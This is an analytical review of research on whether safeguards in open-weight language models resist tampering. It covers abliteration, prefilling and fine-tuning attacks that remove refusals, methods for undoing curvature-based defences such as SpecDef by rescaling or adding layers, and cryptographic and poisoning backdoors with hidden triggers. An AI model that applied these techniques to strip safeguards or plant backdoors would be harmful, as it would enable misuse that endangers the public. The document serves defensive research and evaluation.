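To learn how well a safeguard will hold up in public, developers need to test it as a persistent attacker would. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used nine kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, and altering a model's internal activations while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they ran an automated search that tried 40 settings to find the most effective.

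The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the search maximized harmfulness without this limit, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. At least one attack raised each model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

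Two of the five defended models did slightly better than the rest. One used CRL, a development of circuit breaking, and reached 0.87 in the worst case, against 0.88 without a defence. The other used TAR and reached about 0.76, but it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10 per cent limit applied to each model's own starting score, so an attacker who broke TAR's refusals still had a model that lacked much of the undefended model's ability.

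In a second experiment, the researchers themselves built seven defences into three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the MMLU-Pro scores of the two Llama models to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness under malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. Four other defences changed average harmfulness by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

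Hossain and colleagues then tested two of the defences against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples, and searched for the best settings for each defence. Tuning Booster, which penalizes quick progress on harmful training, reduced harmfulness after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3. A tuned version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with or without tuning.

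### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested safeguards against retraining with two attacks that don't require it. The first was abliteration, the weight edit that Heretic automates. The second was prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue.

The researchers trained their own versions of TAR and the self-destruction defence SEAM. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, prefilling alone raised the share of harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark that succeeded only from 2 to 6 per cent against SEAM and from 5 to 9 per cent against TAR. Abliteration raised the share to 73 per cent against SEAM and 26 per cent against TAR. The model without either safeguard reached 85 per cent.

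Those abliteration figures are for an attacker who makes 96 slightly different edits and keeps the best answer to each request. Kuo and colleagues also tried a less demanding approach, in which the attacker picks one edit in advance by testing the candidates on other requests.

| Benchmark and safeguard | No attack | Best of 96 edits | One edit chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% |
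| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 96% | 84% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 62% or 68% | 30% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 93% | 8% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 33% or 77% | 40% |

SEAM usually failed after a single edit, and on HarmBench five edits were enough to reach 90 per cent. TAR held up much better on BeaverTails, where one edit gained the attacker one percentage point. The table gives two values where two tables in the paper disagree, and on HarmBench they differ so much that we can't tell how well TAR resists abliteration. Before any attack, the model with TAR answered 29 per cent of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 7 per cent for the model without it.

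A single edit usually left the model's other abilities intact. SEAM's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent, while TAR's rose from 47.4 to 48.4. The original model had scored 68.0, so TAR had already lowered the score by 20.6 points, far more than the attack changed it.

A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found the same weakness in other models. It tested a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, a model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and an ordinary Qwen model. Some attacks combined malicious instructions with prefilling, and others removed the models' internal refusal pattern. Both approaches substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before a release.

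#### A defence against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues proposed a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, but the attack is abliteration. At each step, the developer abliterates a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful text, and adjusts the original weights to make that text less likely. A second loss trains the model to keep its safe answers.

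On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 per cent. It also made the model refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to TAR lowered abliteration's success rate from 76 to 55 per cent and also reduced mistaken refusals.

The larger Llama model showed why a developer might combine defences:

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuning succeeds | Abliteration succeeds |
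|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning, the attack it had not simulated. The combination was the strongest overall, but abliteration still worked on two thirds of requests. TAR's 83 per cent here is far above the 26 per cent in the first experiment, which used the same benchmark and underlying model. Its resistance to abliteration evidently depends heavily on how researchers train it or set up the test.

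### When the safeguard damages the model

A safeguard can appear to resist an attack because the model no longer works well enough to be dangerous. In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues tested TAR on tasks its designers had not included. They used two published versions of TAR, one from before the designers cleaned the training data and one from after.

| Test | No safeguard | First TAR model | Patched TAR model |
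|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

General knowledge fell by about ten points, as TAR's designers had already reported. Their multiple-choice tests had not revealed the near-total loss of mathematical ability, because a model can answer such a test with single letters but needs several coherent sentences to solve a mathematics problem. Qi and colleagues found that the protected models often wrote nonsense. Both versions also answered more harmful requests of other kinds, possibly because the new training had weakened the model's original refusals.

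The patch for the hidden biosecurity knowledge also left the model unable to discuss ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how unpredictable they were to another language model, GPT-2. Fluent text scores low. The original model scored 3.8, the first TAR model 5.0 and the patched one 16.4.

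Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single score that takes such damage into account. At each point during an attack, they calculate

resistance = safety × ability

Safety is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and ability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the product of the two, averaged over a 500-step attack. A model that answers nothing has a safety of 1 and an ability of 0, so it scores zero.

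Llama 3 with TAR came last of the eleven models tested. The paper gives its score as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another. The model averaged 0.917 for safety and only 0.144 for ability. Guessing among four options would give a safety score of 0.75, so a score above 0.9 suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer.

The best of the defended models scored 0.321. It used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during safety training. An undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be chance. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which had no added defence, had the best score overall, at 0.358.

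The score is also a flawed measure of resistance, because a model can score higher just by never having known much about biosecurity, whether or not anything stops an attacker from teaching it. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini's carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain its result. If so, its rank reflects missing data, which is already one of the exceptions to the equal-powers claim.

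### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that few people are determined attackers. Many users weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for an ordinary purpose. Qi and colleagues accept that a safeguard against this would be useful even if it failed against a deliberate attack. Some evidence suggests that such a safeguard is possible. In TamperBench, average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data was 0.26 for the model with CRL and 0.35 for the undefended one. Tuned defences also did well against the attack that used 2 per cent harmful examples.

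Making a safeguard harder to break is less likely to deter casual users who want a harmful model, because they can download a copy that someone else has altered. Thousands of such copies of ordinary open-weight models are already available. To prevent this, a safeguard would have to withstand everyone willing to publish an altered copy, including the most skilled.

Some safeguards still offer measurable partial resistance. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6 to 50.4 per cent. A developer could report a figure like this if someone independent checked it. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of that review, designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best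 result in independent tests is several hundred.

Ordinary refusals rarely survive more than a few dozen steps, so surviving several hundred is perhaps a tenfold improvement. Running that many steps still takes little compute. At 32,768 tokens per step, the maximum in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, 500 steps on a model with 8 billion weights would take about 33 minutes on one chip.

Designers can also repair weaknesses that others find. The patched TAR model no longer revealed its biosecurity knowledge when the question format changed, and ART made abliteration less successful. But a repair protects only models released after it, and each of these two either created new problems or left most of the old one unsolved.

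### What repeated failure can and cannot prove

A successful attack is conclusive for the model and safeguard it was used on, since anyone with the same file can repeat it, but a failed attack shows much less. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che and colleagues point out that testing a model with particular inputs gives only a lower bound on the worst it might do. Likewise, the worst result researchers obtain by tampering is a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. VAA's success on Zephyr is therefore weaker evidence than Vaccine's failure on Llama 2.

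Researchers have broken many defences, and each new failure makes it less likely that the next defence of the same kind will hold, though these failures don't prove that every safeguard will fail. Qi and colleagues compare this record to that of defences against inputs designed to fool image classifiers. After a decade of work on those defences, researchers were still breaking published ones with slight changes to known attacks.

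This argument is weaker than the number of failures makes it look, because the tests are not independent. TAR appears in five of the studies, and the 72 runs by Zloczower and colleagues come from six defences and one dataset. Most of the defences also share a basic design, in which the developer prepares the model for a limited attack and hopes that the protection extends further. The repeated failure of early ciphers did not prove that a good cipher was impossible, and a safeguard based on a different principle might likewise do better.

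The failures also support only part of the equal-powers claim. That claim allows for a holder who lacks the necessary compute, so a safeguard that nobody had enough compute to break would be consistent with it. The tests add evidence that breaking these safeguards has so far taken little compute.

None of these studies tested a tamper-resistant safeguard on a model with more than 8 billion weights. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, and found them about as easy to alter as smaller ones, but neither had an added defence. The largest open-weight models now have trillions of weights. Adding a safeguard might damage models of that size less, or it might leave attackers more ways around it. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, abliteration worked better against SEAM on larger models, succeeding 38 per cent of the time with 1 billion weights and 73 per cent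 with 8 billion.

Developers could provide better evidence but rarely do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tampering.

Most of the tests also measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, rather than how capable it is of causing harm. StrongREJECT scores whether an answer is specific and convincing, but a small model can give a specific, convincing and wrong answer about a weapon. The biosecurity questions come closer to measuring knowledge, though they are multiple-choice questions on a proxy for the dangerous subject. Compliance is enough to support the claim that a holder of the weights can in principle do whatever the developer can, because it shows that a holder has removed refusals, which the developer could also do. Estimating the risk to the public would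 also require knowing what the altered model can help people do.

Hossain and colleagues also limited TamperBench to defences meant to make a model refuse, leaving out those that keep it from learning dangerous material in the first place. The failures described here therefore mostly don't involve filtered pretraining data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers can make refusals and the suppression of knowledge resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

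## Can it be proved that slowing down retraining always fails?

Nobody has proved that every safeguard of this kind must fail, but Rosati and colleagues have proved a limit for a large class of them. These safeguards slow training by changing how sharply the loss curves around the published weights. Under the proof's assumptions, someone with the weights can undo such a safeguard by adding layers to the model before retraining it. The resources this takes grow only in proportion to the number of layers added.

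### Steep curvature forces small steps

Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A training step follows the gradient at the current weights, so it works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same throughout the step. Where the loss curves sharply, a long step overshoots the lowest point and may end at a higher loss than it started. If the largest curvature is L, plain gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 2/L.

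A model that multiplies two weights together shows how a developer could exploit this:

output = a × b × input

Suppose the correct output for an input of 1 is 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)². Whenever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the largest curvature is a² + b².

| Weights | Output for an input of 1 | Largest curvature | Stable learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 2 | Below 1 |
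| a = 100, b = 0.01 | 1 | About 10,000 | Below 0.0002 |

Both versions give the same output for every input, but they respond very differently to training. Suppose a holder wants an output of 2 instead and uses a learning rate of 0.1. One step takes the first version's output from 1 to 1.21. The same step takes the second version's output from 1 to about 1,001, and further steps make it worse.

The holder can choose a much lower learning rate, but then other parts of the model may learn very slowly. Suppose a third weight, c, has a curvature of 1 and doesn't interact with a or b. At a learning rate of 1/L, each step removes a fraction 1/L of the remaining error in c. Removing 99 per cent of the error takes seven steps when L is 2 and about 46,000 when L is 10,000.

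A holder who sees both numbers can rescale them. Dividing a by 100 and multiplying b by 100 gives a = 1 and b = 1. This doesn't change any output or require any training data, and training then works normally again.

### From two numbers to a language model

Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow training. A developer could leave the model in a bad local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the loss. But such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and adding noise to the training can get a model out of them. A developer could also try to move the weights far from those the attacker wants, but this has not worked well because a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for a new task. The remaining option was to increase the curvature of the loss.

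The full set of curvatures for a model, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so nobody can calculate it for billions of weights. The researchers found a shortcut through singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They proved that

largest curvature ≥ s(A) × s(W) × s(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here s(W) is the largest singular value of a weight matrix W, and s(A) and s(C) are singular values of the parts of the calculation on either side of it. The cosines measure how closely the matrices' stretching directions align. If the other factors stay the same, doubling s(W) doubles the minimum curvature. In a small three-layer network, raising s(W) from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature of the network's output from an average of 1.5 to 580.

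Their safeguard, spectral deformation (SpecDef), applies the trick with a = 100 and b = 0.01 to whole matrices:

1. The developer chooses a few weight matrices, by default five at random.
2. A standard calculation separates each matrix into directions and singular values.
3. The developer multiplies the largest singular values, by default the top 25, by a large number α.
4. The developer inserts an extra layer after each changed matrix to shrink the same directions by α, so the model's outputs stay the same.

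Applying this to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. If α is large enough, a learning rate low enough to keep training stable is too low to teach the model anything. To choose α, the developer first finds the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. Many language models learn nothing at rates below one millionth, so Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with an α of a million.

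### SpecDef against ordinary fine-tuning

SpecDef worked well against people who fine-tuned the model without first undoing SpecDef's change to it. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had already been through unlearning, then tried to restore the model's biosecurity knowledge at five learning rates. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60 per cent accuracy after an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the rate. With SpecDef at an α of 10,000, the model broke in every run, after an average of 13 steps or fewer at each rate.

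The researchers counted a model as broken when its perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled. SpecDef is therefore closer to the self-destruction defences than to those that only block learning. When an α of 10,000 was applied to enough layers, attempts to teach an image generator an erased Van Gogh style produced only black pictures. Before any attack, however, SpecDef changed the language model's scores on general tests by no more than one point, even with an α of one billion.

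Removing refusals was harder to prevent than restoring knowledge. With an α of 10,000, some training runs on harmful questions and answers broke the model, but others made it harmful first. Only with an α of one million did the model break in every run at every learning rate. For gpt-oss with 20 billion weights, an α of 10,000 was enough to break the model in every run that used LoRA.

Too small an α can help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, a model protected by RepNoise gave harmful answers only 9.8 per cent of the time after 2,597 steps. When the researchers added SpecDef with an α of 1,000, the model gave harmful answers 70.5 per cent of the time after an average of 40 steps. Larger curvature can come with larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps remain stable.

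The researchers also tried optimizers that take curvature into account. The best of them, Muon, still broke the model when α was 100,000. They also tried rounding the weights to lower precision and scaling them down, but both destroyed the model.

But the researchers acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure. An attacker can multiply each altered matrix by the extra layer that compensates for it and recover the original matrix, just as the holder of the two-number model can restore a = 1 and b = 1. SpecDef also hinders harmless training as much as harmful training. The developer can avoid this by keeping the original weights, but a holder who finds the extra layers can recover essentially the same weights in one calculation that takes little compute.

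### How much did earlier safeguards slow relearning?

Rosati and colleagues also measured how quickly fine-tuning restored biosecurity knowledge to models with earlier safeguards. They trained each model on up to 1,020 multiple-choice questions, six at a time, and tested it on 255 others. The table gives the average number of training steps needed to pass 60 per cent accuracy, with multiples of the undefended model's figure in brackets.

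| Learning rate | Undefended Llama | TAR | *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached in 510 (over 5.5×) | No result |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 (4.2×) | No result |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 (3.8×) | No result |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 (3.3×) | Not reached in 510 (over 25×) |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 (6.6×) | 126 (12.6×) |

An attacker would choose the most effective rate for each model. At those rates, relearning took 6.6 times as long with TAR as for the undefended model, and 12.6 times as long with *Deep Ignorance*. Even 126 steps cover only 756 examples, which a single chip can process quickly. The multiples are rough because the step counts go up in tens, so the undefended model may have needed fewer than its recorded 10 steps.

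The multiples for *Deep Ignorance* are especially uncertain because the model is not a version of Llama, and even its unfiltered counterpart learns effectively only at learning rates of 0.00001 or higher. The Llama baseline is also slightly unclear, since the paper's table lists Llama 3.1 and the appendix lists Llama 3.

The result for *Deep Ignorance* is consistent with its resistance to 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers. Here the attacker trained on questions from the same collection as the test, which can teach a model both biology and how to spot likely answers. O'Brien and colleagues had removed questions that reward such guessing.

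### The proof that extra layers can undo the slowdown

Merging the added layers defeats SpecDef as published, but a developer might hide the change so well that nobody could tell which layers to merge. Rosati and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that would work without knowing which layers those were.

They first showed that a developer who wants to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the outputs can do it only by changing the weight matrices, because the rest of the network has only a limited effect on curvature. Theorem 7 in their paper proves this for feed-forward networks, in which each layer passes its results to the next. The theorem assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that neither the activation functions, which are the nonlinear operations between the weight matrices, nor their first two derivatives greatly magnify differences.

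Theorem 8 gives the cost of reversing such a change. Suppose a network has n layers and M is the largest singular value in any of its weight matrices. For any whole number k, a holder can reduce the largest singular value to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n linear layers, which are layers that only multiply by a matrix.

For example, if M is 10,000 and k is 4, the largest singular value falls to 10. The holder splits each matrix into a chain of four, which together stretch the input by 10 × 10 × 10 × 10. This requires up to three added layers for each original layer, or up to 96 for a network with 32 layers.

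The number of layers the holder must add grows much more slowly than the singular value M that the safeguard creates. If the developer raises M from 10,000 to 100 million, the holder can still bring it down to 10 with k = 8, which means adding seven layers per original layer instead of three.

The theorem limits the singular values of each matrix, but this alone doesn't guarantee fast training. Four layers that each stretch an input by 10 still stretch it by 10,000 together. Rosati and colleagues connect the theorem to training speed using experiments and an upper limit on curvature.

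The first experiment used a single learning rate and an 8-billion-weight Llama model with one layer protected. The unprotected model regained 60 per cent accuracy in 80 steps.

| SpecDef multiplier α | Added layers needed | Steps to regain 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 130 |
| 1 million | 2 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 30 |

The model broke with fewer added layers. Splitting a multiplier of one million across two matrices gives each 1,000, which was still too high. Splitting it across three gives each 100, and training worked.

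Protecting every layer made the attack take more memory and time because moderate stretches multiply from one layer to the next. The test used SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, whose refusals normally disappear within 10 training steps. SpecDef roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing it then required a further increase of about four times for an α of 100,000, six times for one million and ten times for 10 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average training step went from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

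A cost ratio of 3 or even 10 is far below the ratio of about 1,300 in the earlier distillation example. The holder can also shrink the model again after training by multiplying the added layers' matrices together, since there is nothing nonlinear between them. Memory could still be an obstacle for someone whose machines can barely fit a model with trillions of weights.

### High curvature alone does not guarantee slow training

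Other researchers have tried to state exactly when a model will resist training. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) analysed linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They used the condition number of the Hessian, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In the earlier example with the third weight, c, the ratio of the steepest direction's curvature to c's is 2 or 10,000. Zheng and colleagues trained models to have a high condition number on a harmful task while keeping them useful for other tasks.

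*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) objects that a high condition number is necessary but not sufficient for slow training. The standard formula sets only a maximum on the error that remains after a given number of steps, so the actual error can be low even when the maximum is high.

In the two-number model at a = 100 and b = 0.01, a holder who wants to change the output from 1 to 2 can use a learning rate of 0.0001. The gradient for b is −100, so one step raises b from 0.01 to 0.02 and the output to 2. The high curvature requires a small learning rate, but the large gradient makes up for it.

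Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a minimum for the remaining error as well. For very small learning rates, it has the form

remaining error ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^t × starting error − G

κ is the condition number, t is the number of steps, and G is a sum that grows with the squares of the gradients at each step. The error is how far the loss is above its lowest possible value. If κ is 10,000, the first term is still about 90 per cent of the starting error after 1,000 steps. But if the gradients are large, G can cancel the first term, and the formula then gives no guarantee. A developer therefore needs small gradients as well as a high condition number.

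Their method, BECON, trains a model so that one step towards harmful behaviour barely lowers the harmful loss, creating a flat region they call a plateau. It also raises the condition number. They report that BECON protects language models against harmful fine-tuning while largely preserving the models' ability to learn other tasks.

These bounds are a positive result, but they depend on strong assumptions. The loss must be shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the attacker must use plain gradient descent. The bounds also apply only to training that starts from a particular set of weights, so they don't cover an attacker who rescales the weights first.

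Rescaling the weights can enlarge gradients that were too small for training to progress. Suppose the target output is 1 and the developer publishes the two-number model with a = b = 0.001. The output is 0.000001 and both gradients are about −0.001, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 hardly changes anything. Anyone holding the weights can set a to 1 and b to 0.000001, which keeps the output the same but makes the gradient for b about −1. The same step then raises the output to about 0.1.

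### Removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing all harmful information from a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They measured information with mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help you predict the other.

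Their simplest counterexample has one weight, a, and computes output = a × input. The input is either 1 or −1, and the harmful task is to return the input. If the developer publishes the model with a = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the right answer. But the gradient is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and solves the task. Mutual information alone therefore cannot guarantee more than one step of resistance.

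With two weights, the result also depends on how the developer removes the information. Both a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 make the output zero. One training step from the first pair reaches a = b = 1, but at the second pair both gradients are zero, so training changes neither weight. A holder can still change b from 0 to 1 by hand, which doesn't affect the output, and then train from the first pair. The paper uses the two pairs only to show that the choice of weights matters, but this manual change follows from its example.

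The researchers conclude that if such a guarantee depends on something that rescaling doesn't change, it must hold even for the rescaled version that learns fastest. For example, a very small language model took 280 steps to recover after they used unlearning on it. A rescaling that left its outputs unchanged cut this to 25 steps, although they made this comparison only once.

They applied the same idea to the *Deep Ignorance* models. In a language model's attention layers, query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Multiplying one by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the result unchanged but alters how the model learns. They then fine-tuned each version three times on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, for 293 steps each time.

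| Version | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slowed by rescaling | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, sped up by rescaling | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model needed 1.2 times as many steps as the unfiltered one to reach 60 per cent on the training questions, a much smaller difference than the comparison with Llama suggests. Rescaling removed even that difference. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering.

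That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. On unseen questions, the sped-up filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one, though with only three runs the difference could be chance. An attacker could also try to speed up the unfiltered model. Rescaling makes a model learn faster but doesn't add any facts, so a holder still has to find the missing text. The experiment shows that the number of steps needed for relearning is a poor measure of how much knowledge a developer has removed.

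### What the theorems leave open

Rosati and colleagues proved a limit on safeguards that work by controlling how fast training converges. They argue that any method designed to make harmful training take as long as possible falls into this class. But part of their argument is a review of alternatives, such as bad local minima, and they acknowledge that they simply know of no other way to do it. Theorem 7 also concerns unlimited increases in curvature. A developer might find another way to get a smaller but still useful slowdown, and the evidence against TAR's several-fold slowdown comes from experiments rather than this theorem.

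A safeguard might also rely on a part that a holder can't easily remove. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) inserts an extra layer near the end of a model to block harmful training. It assumes that removing this layer would have a significant downside, which a developer would have to prove, and suggests merging the layer with neighbouring parts to make removal harder.

Proofs that apply to narrower attacks may still be useful. SpecDef's designers recommend methods like theirs to prevent people from accidentally removing safeguards, and suggest that future versions could block only certain kinds of training. *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*, a later paper from the same group, pursues this idea. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say the group's guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

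The theorem does not establish the minimum resources an attacker needs, and it does not cover attackers with enough resources to distil or retrain the model. Rosati and colleagues also leave open whether cryptography, secure hardware or a different model architecture could provide security. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls research into mathematically verifiable security boundaries promising, but notes that nobody has yet demonstrated such boundaries on a frontier model.

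## Can a secret give the developer a power that other holders lack?

A secret can let a developer trigger hidden behaviour in a published model that nobody else can trigger. This is a much smaller power than control over what other people do with their copies. To have that control, the developer would need a secret that makes changing the weights easier for it than for other holders, or one that stops them from changing the weights at all. Cryptographers have proved strong results about triggering hidden behaviour. Their results offer much less help with making changes easier for the developer, and none of them keeps a holder from altering or replacing a model.

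### Triggering behaviour that others cannot find

The simplest backdoor responds to a fixed phrase, so anyone who learns the phrase can use it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build one that works only for the owner of a secret key. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell applicants small changes to their paperwork that guarantee approval, without the bank finding out.

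Their method uses a digital signature, which has two keys. The owner of the signing key keeps it secret and uses it to produce signatures for messages. Anyone can have the verification key, which shows whether a signature is valid but doesn't help in making one. The backdoor works as follows:

1. The developer generates the two keys and puts only the verification key in the model.
2. It treats every input as having three parts: ordinary content w, one bit y that stands for the answer the developer wants, and space for a signature σ.
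3. It adds a small network, running alongside the original model h, that checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y.
4. If the signature is valid, this network overrides the model and outputs (−1)^y, so a y of 0 gives +1 and a y of 1 gives −1. Otherwise the output is h(w, y, σ), as before.

To trigger the backdoor, the developer signs w and y and writes the result into the input. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits, which could be the least important digits of the numbers in a loan application. Someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one, because old signatures don't help forge new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

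#### What "undetectable" means

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if people who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly tell the altered model from a clean one. The signature backdoor meets this standard, since a tester would have to produce a valid signature to see any difference. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them.

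White-box undetectability is a stricter standard. It requires that even holders, who have the architecture and all the weights, can't tell the difference. The signature backdoor doesn't guarantee this, because someone who studies the network may notice that part of it checks signatures. But that person still can't find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for a much simpler model, which has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights. An honest trainer draws these weights from a normal distribution, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and reverses the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as solving certain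 problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't do efficiently.

This backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees the same input before and after the developer alters it can subtract one version from the other to get the key. The researchers also describe it as a proof of concept, because developers normally train a network's random starting weights, and the backdoor might not survive training.

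#### Backdoors in language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to neural networks in general, provided the developer obfuscates every model before publishing it. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it as an equivalent program that nobody can make sense of. A model with a backdoor then looks the same as a clean model obfuscated in the same way, although the obfuscation itself may be obvious.

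Kalavasis and colleagues describe a language model that contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a message hidden in the prompt selects between them. The message could consist of typing errors. For each word on a list, the normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit key would need 128 such words, so a prompt with this trigger would look strange. A holder could also disable the trigger by having another model correct the spelling first. They acknowledge this defence but expect that a modified attack could get around it.

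Andis Draguns and colleagues avoided obfuscation by writing cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), they claim that people who have the weights still can't elicit the hidden behaviour.

| Backdoor | How the secret enters the model | Claim about people who have the weights |
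|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | The developer adds a network | They may notice the checker but can't trigger it |
| Random cosine units | The developer chooses the "random" numbers | They can't detect it, but one example reveals the key |
| Obfuscated network | The developer adds a trigger, then obfuscates | They can't tell it from a clean obfuscated model |
| Cryptographic transformer | The developer writes the weights directly | They can't elicit the behaviour |

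All four backdoors let the developer trigger something, but none makes the weights easier for the developer to change or harder for anyone else to change.

The developer also needs a way to get its input to the model. In the loan example, the applicants deliver that input. The developer has no such channel to a copy that a stranger runs on a private computer, so even a perfect backdoor would give the developer no influence over that copy.

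### Can ordinary training install a cryptographic backdoor?

A developer can plant a backdoor with much less effort by fine-tuning the model on poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the hidden behaviour. Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted this way can't be cryptographically strong if the secret rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through the examples' labels.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 inputs labelled according to a secret rule, and the model then recognizes new triggers correctly. Anyone else with that many labelled examples can run the same training procedure to learn the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the developer's training will fail too.

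Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, divided the sum by 1,024 and fired if the remainder was at least 512.

A smaller version could take three input numbers, multiply them by secret weights of 3, 7 and 1, and divide the sum by 10. The input 2, 5, 4 gives 6 + 35 + 4 = 45. The remainder is 5, which is at least half of 10, so the backdoor activates. The input 2, 5, 3 gives 44 and a remainder of 4, so it doesn't.

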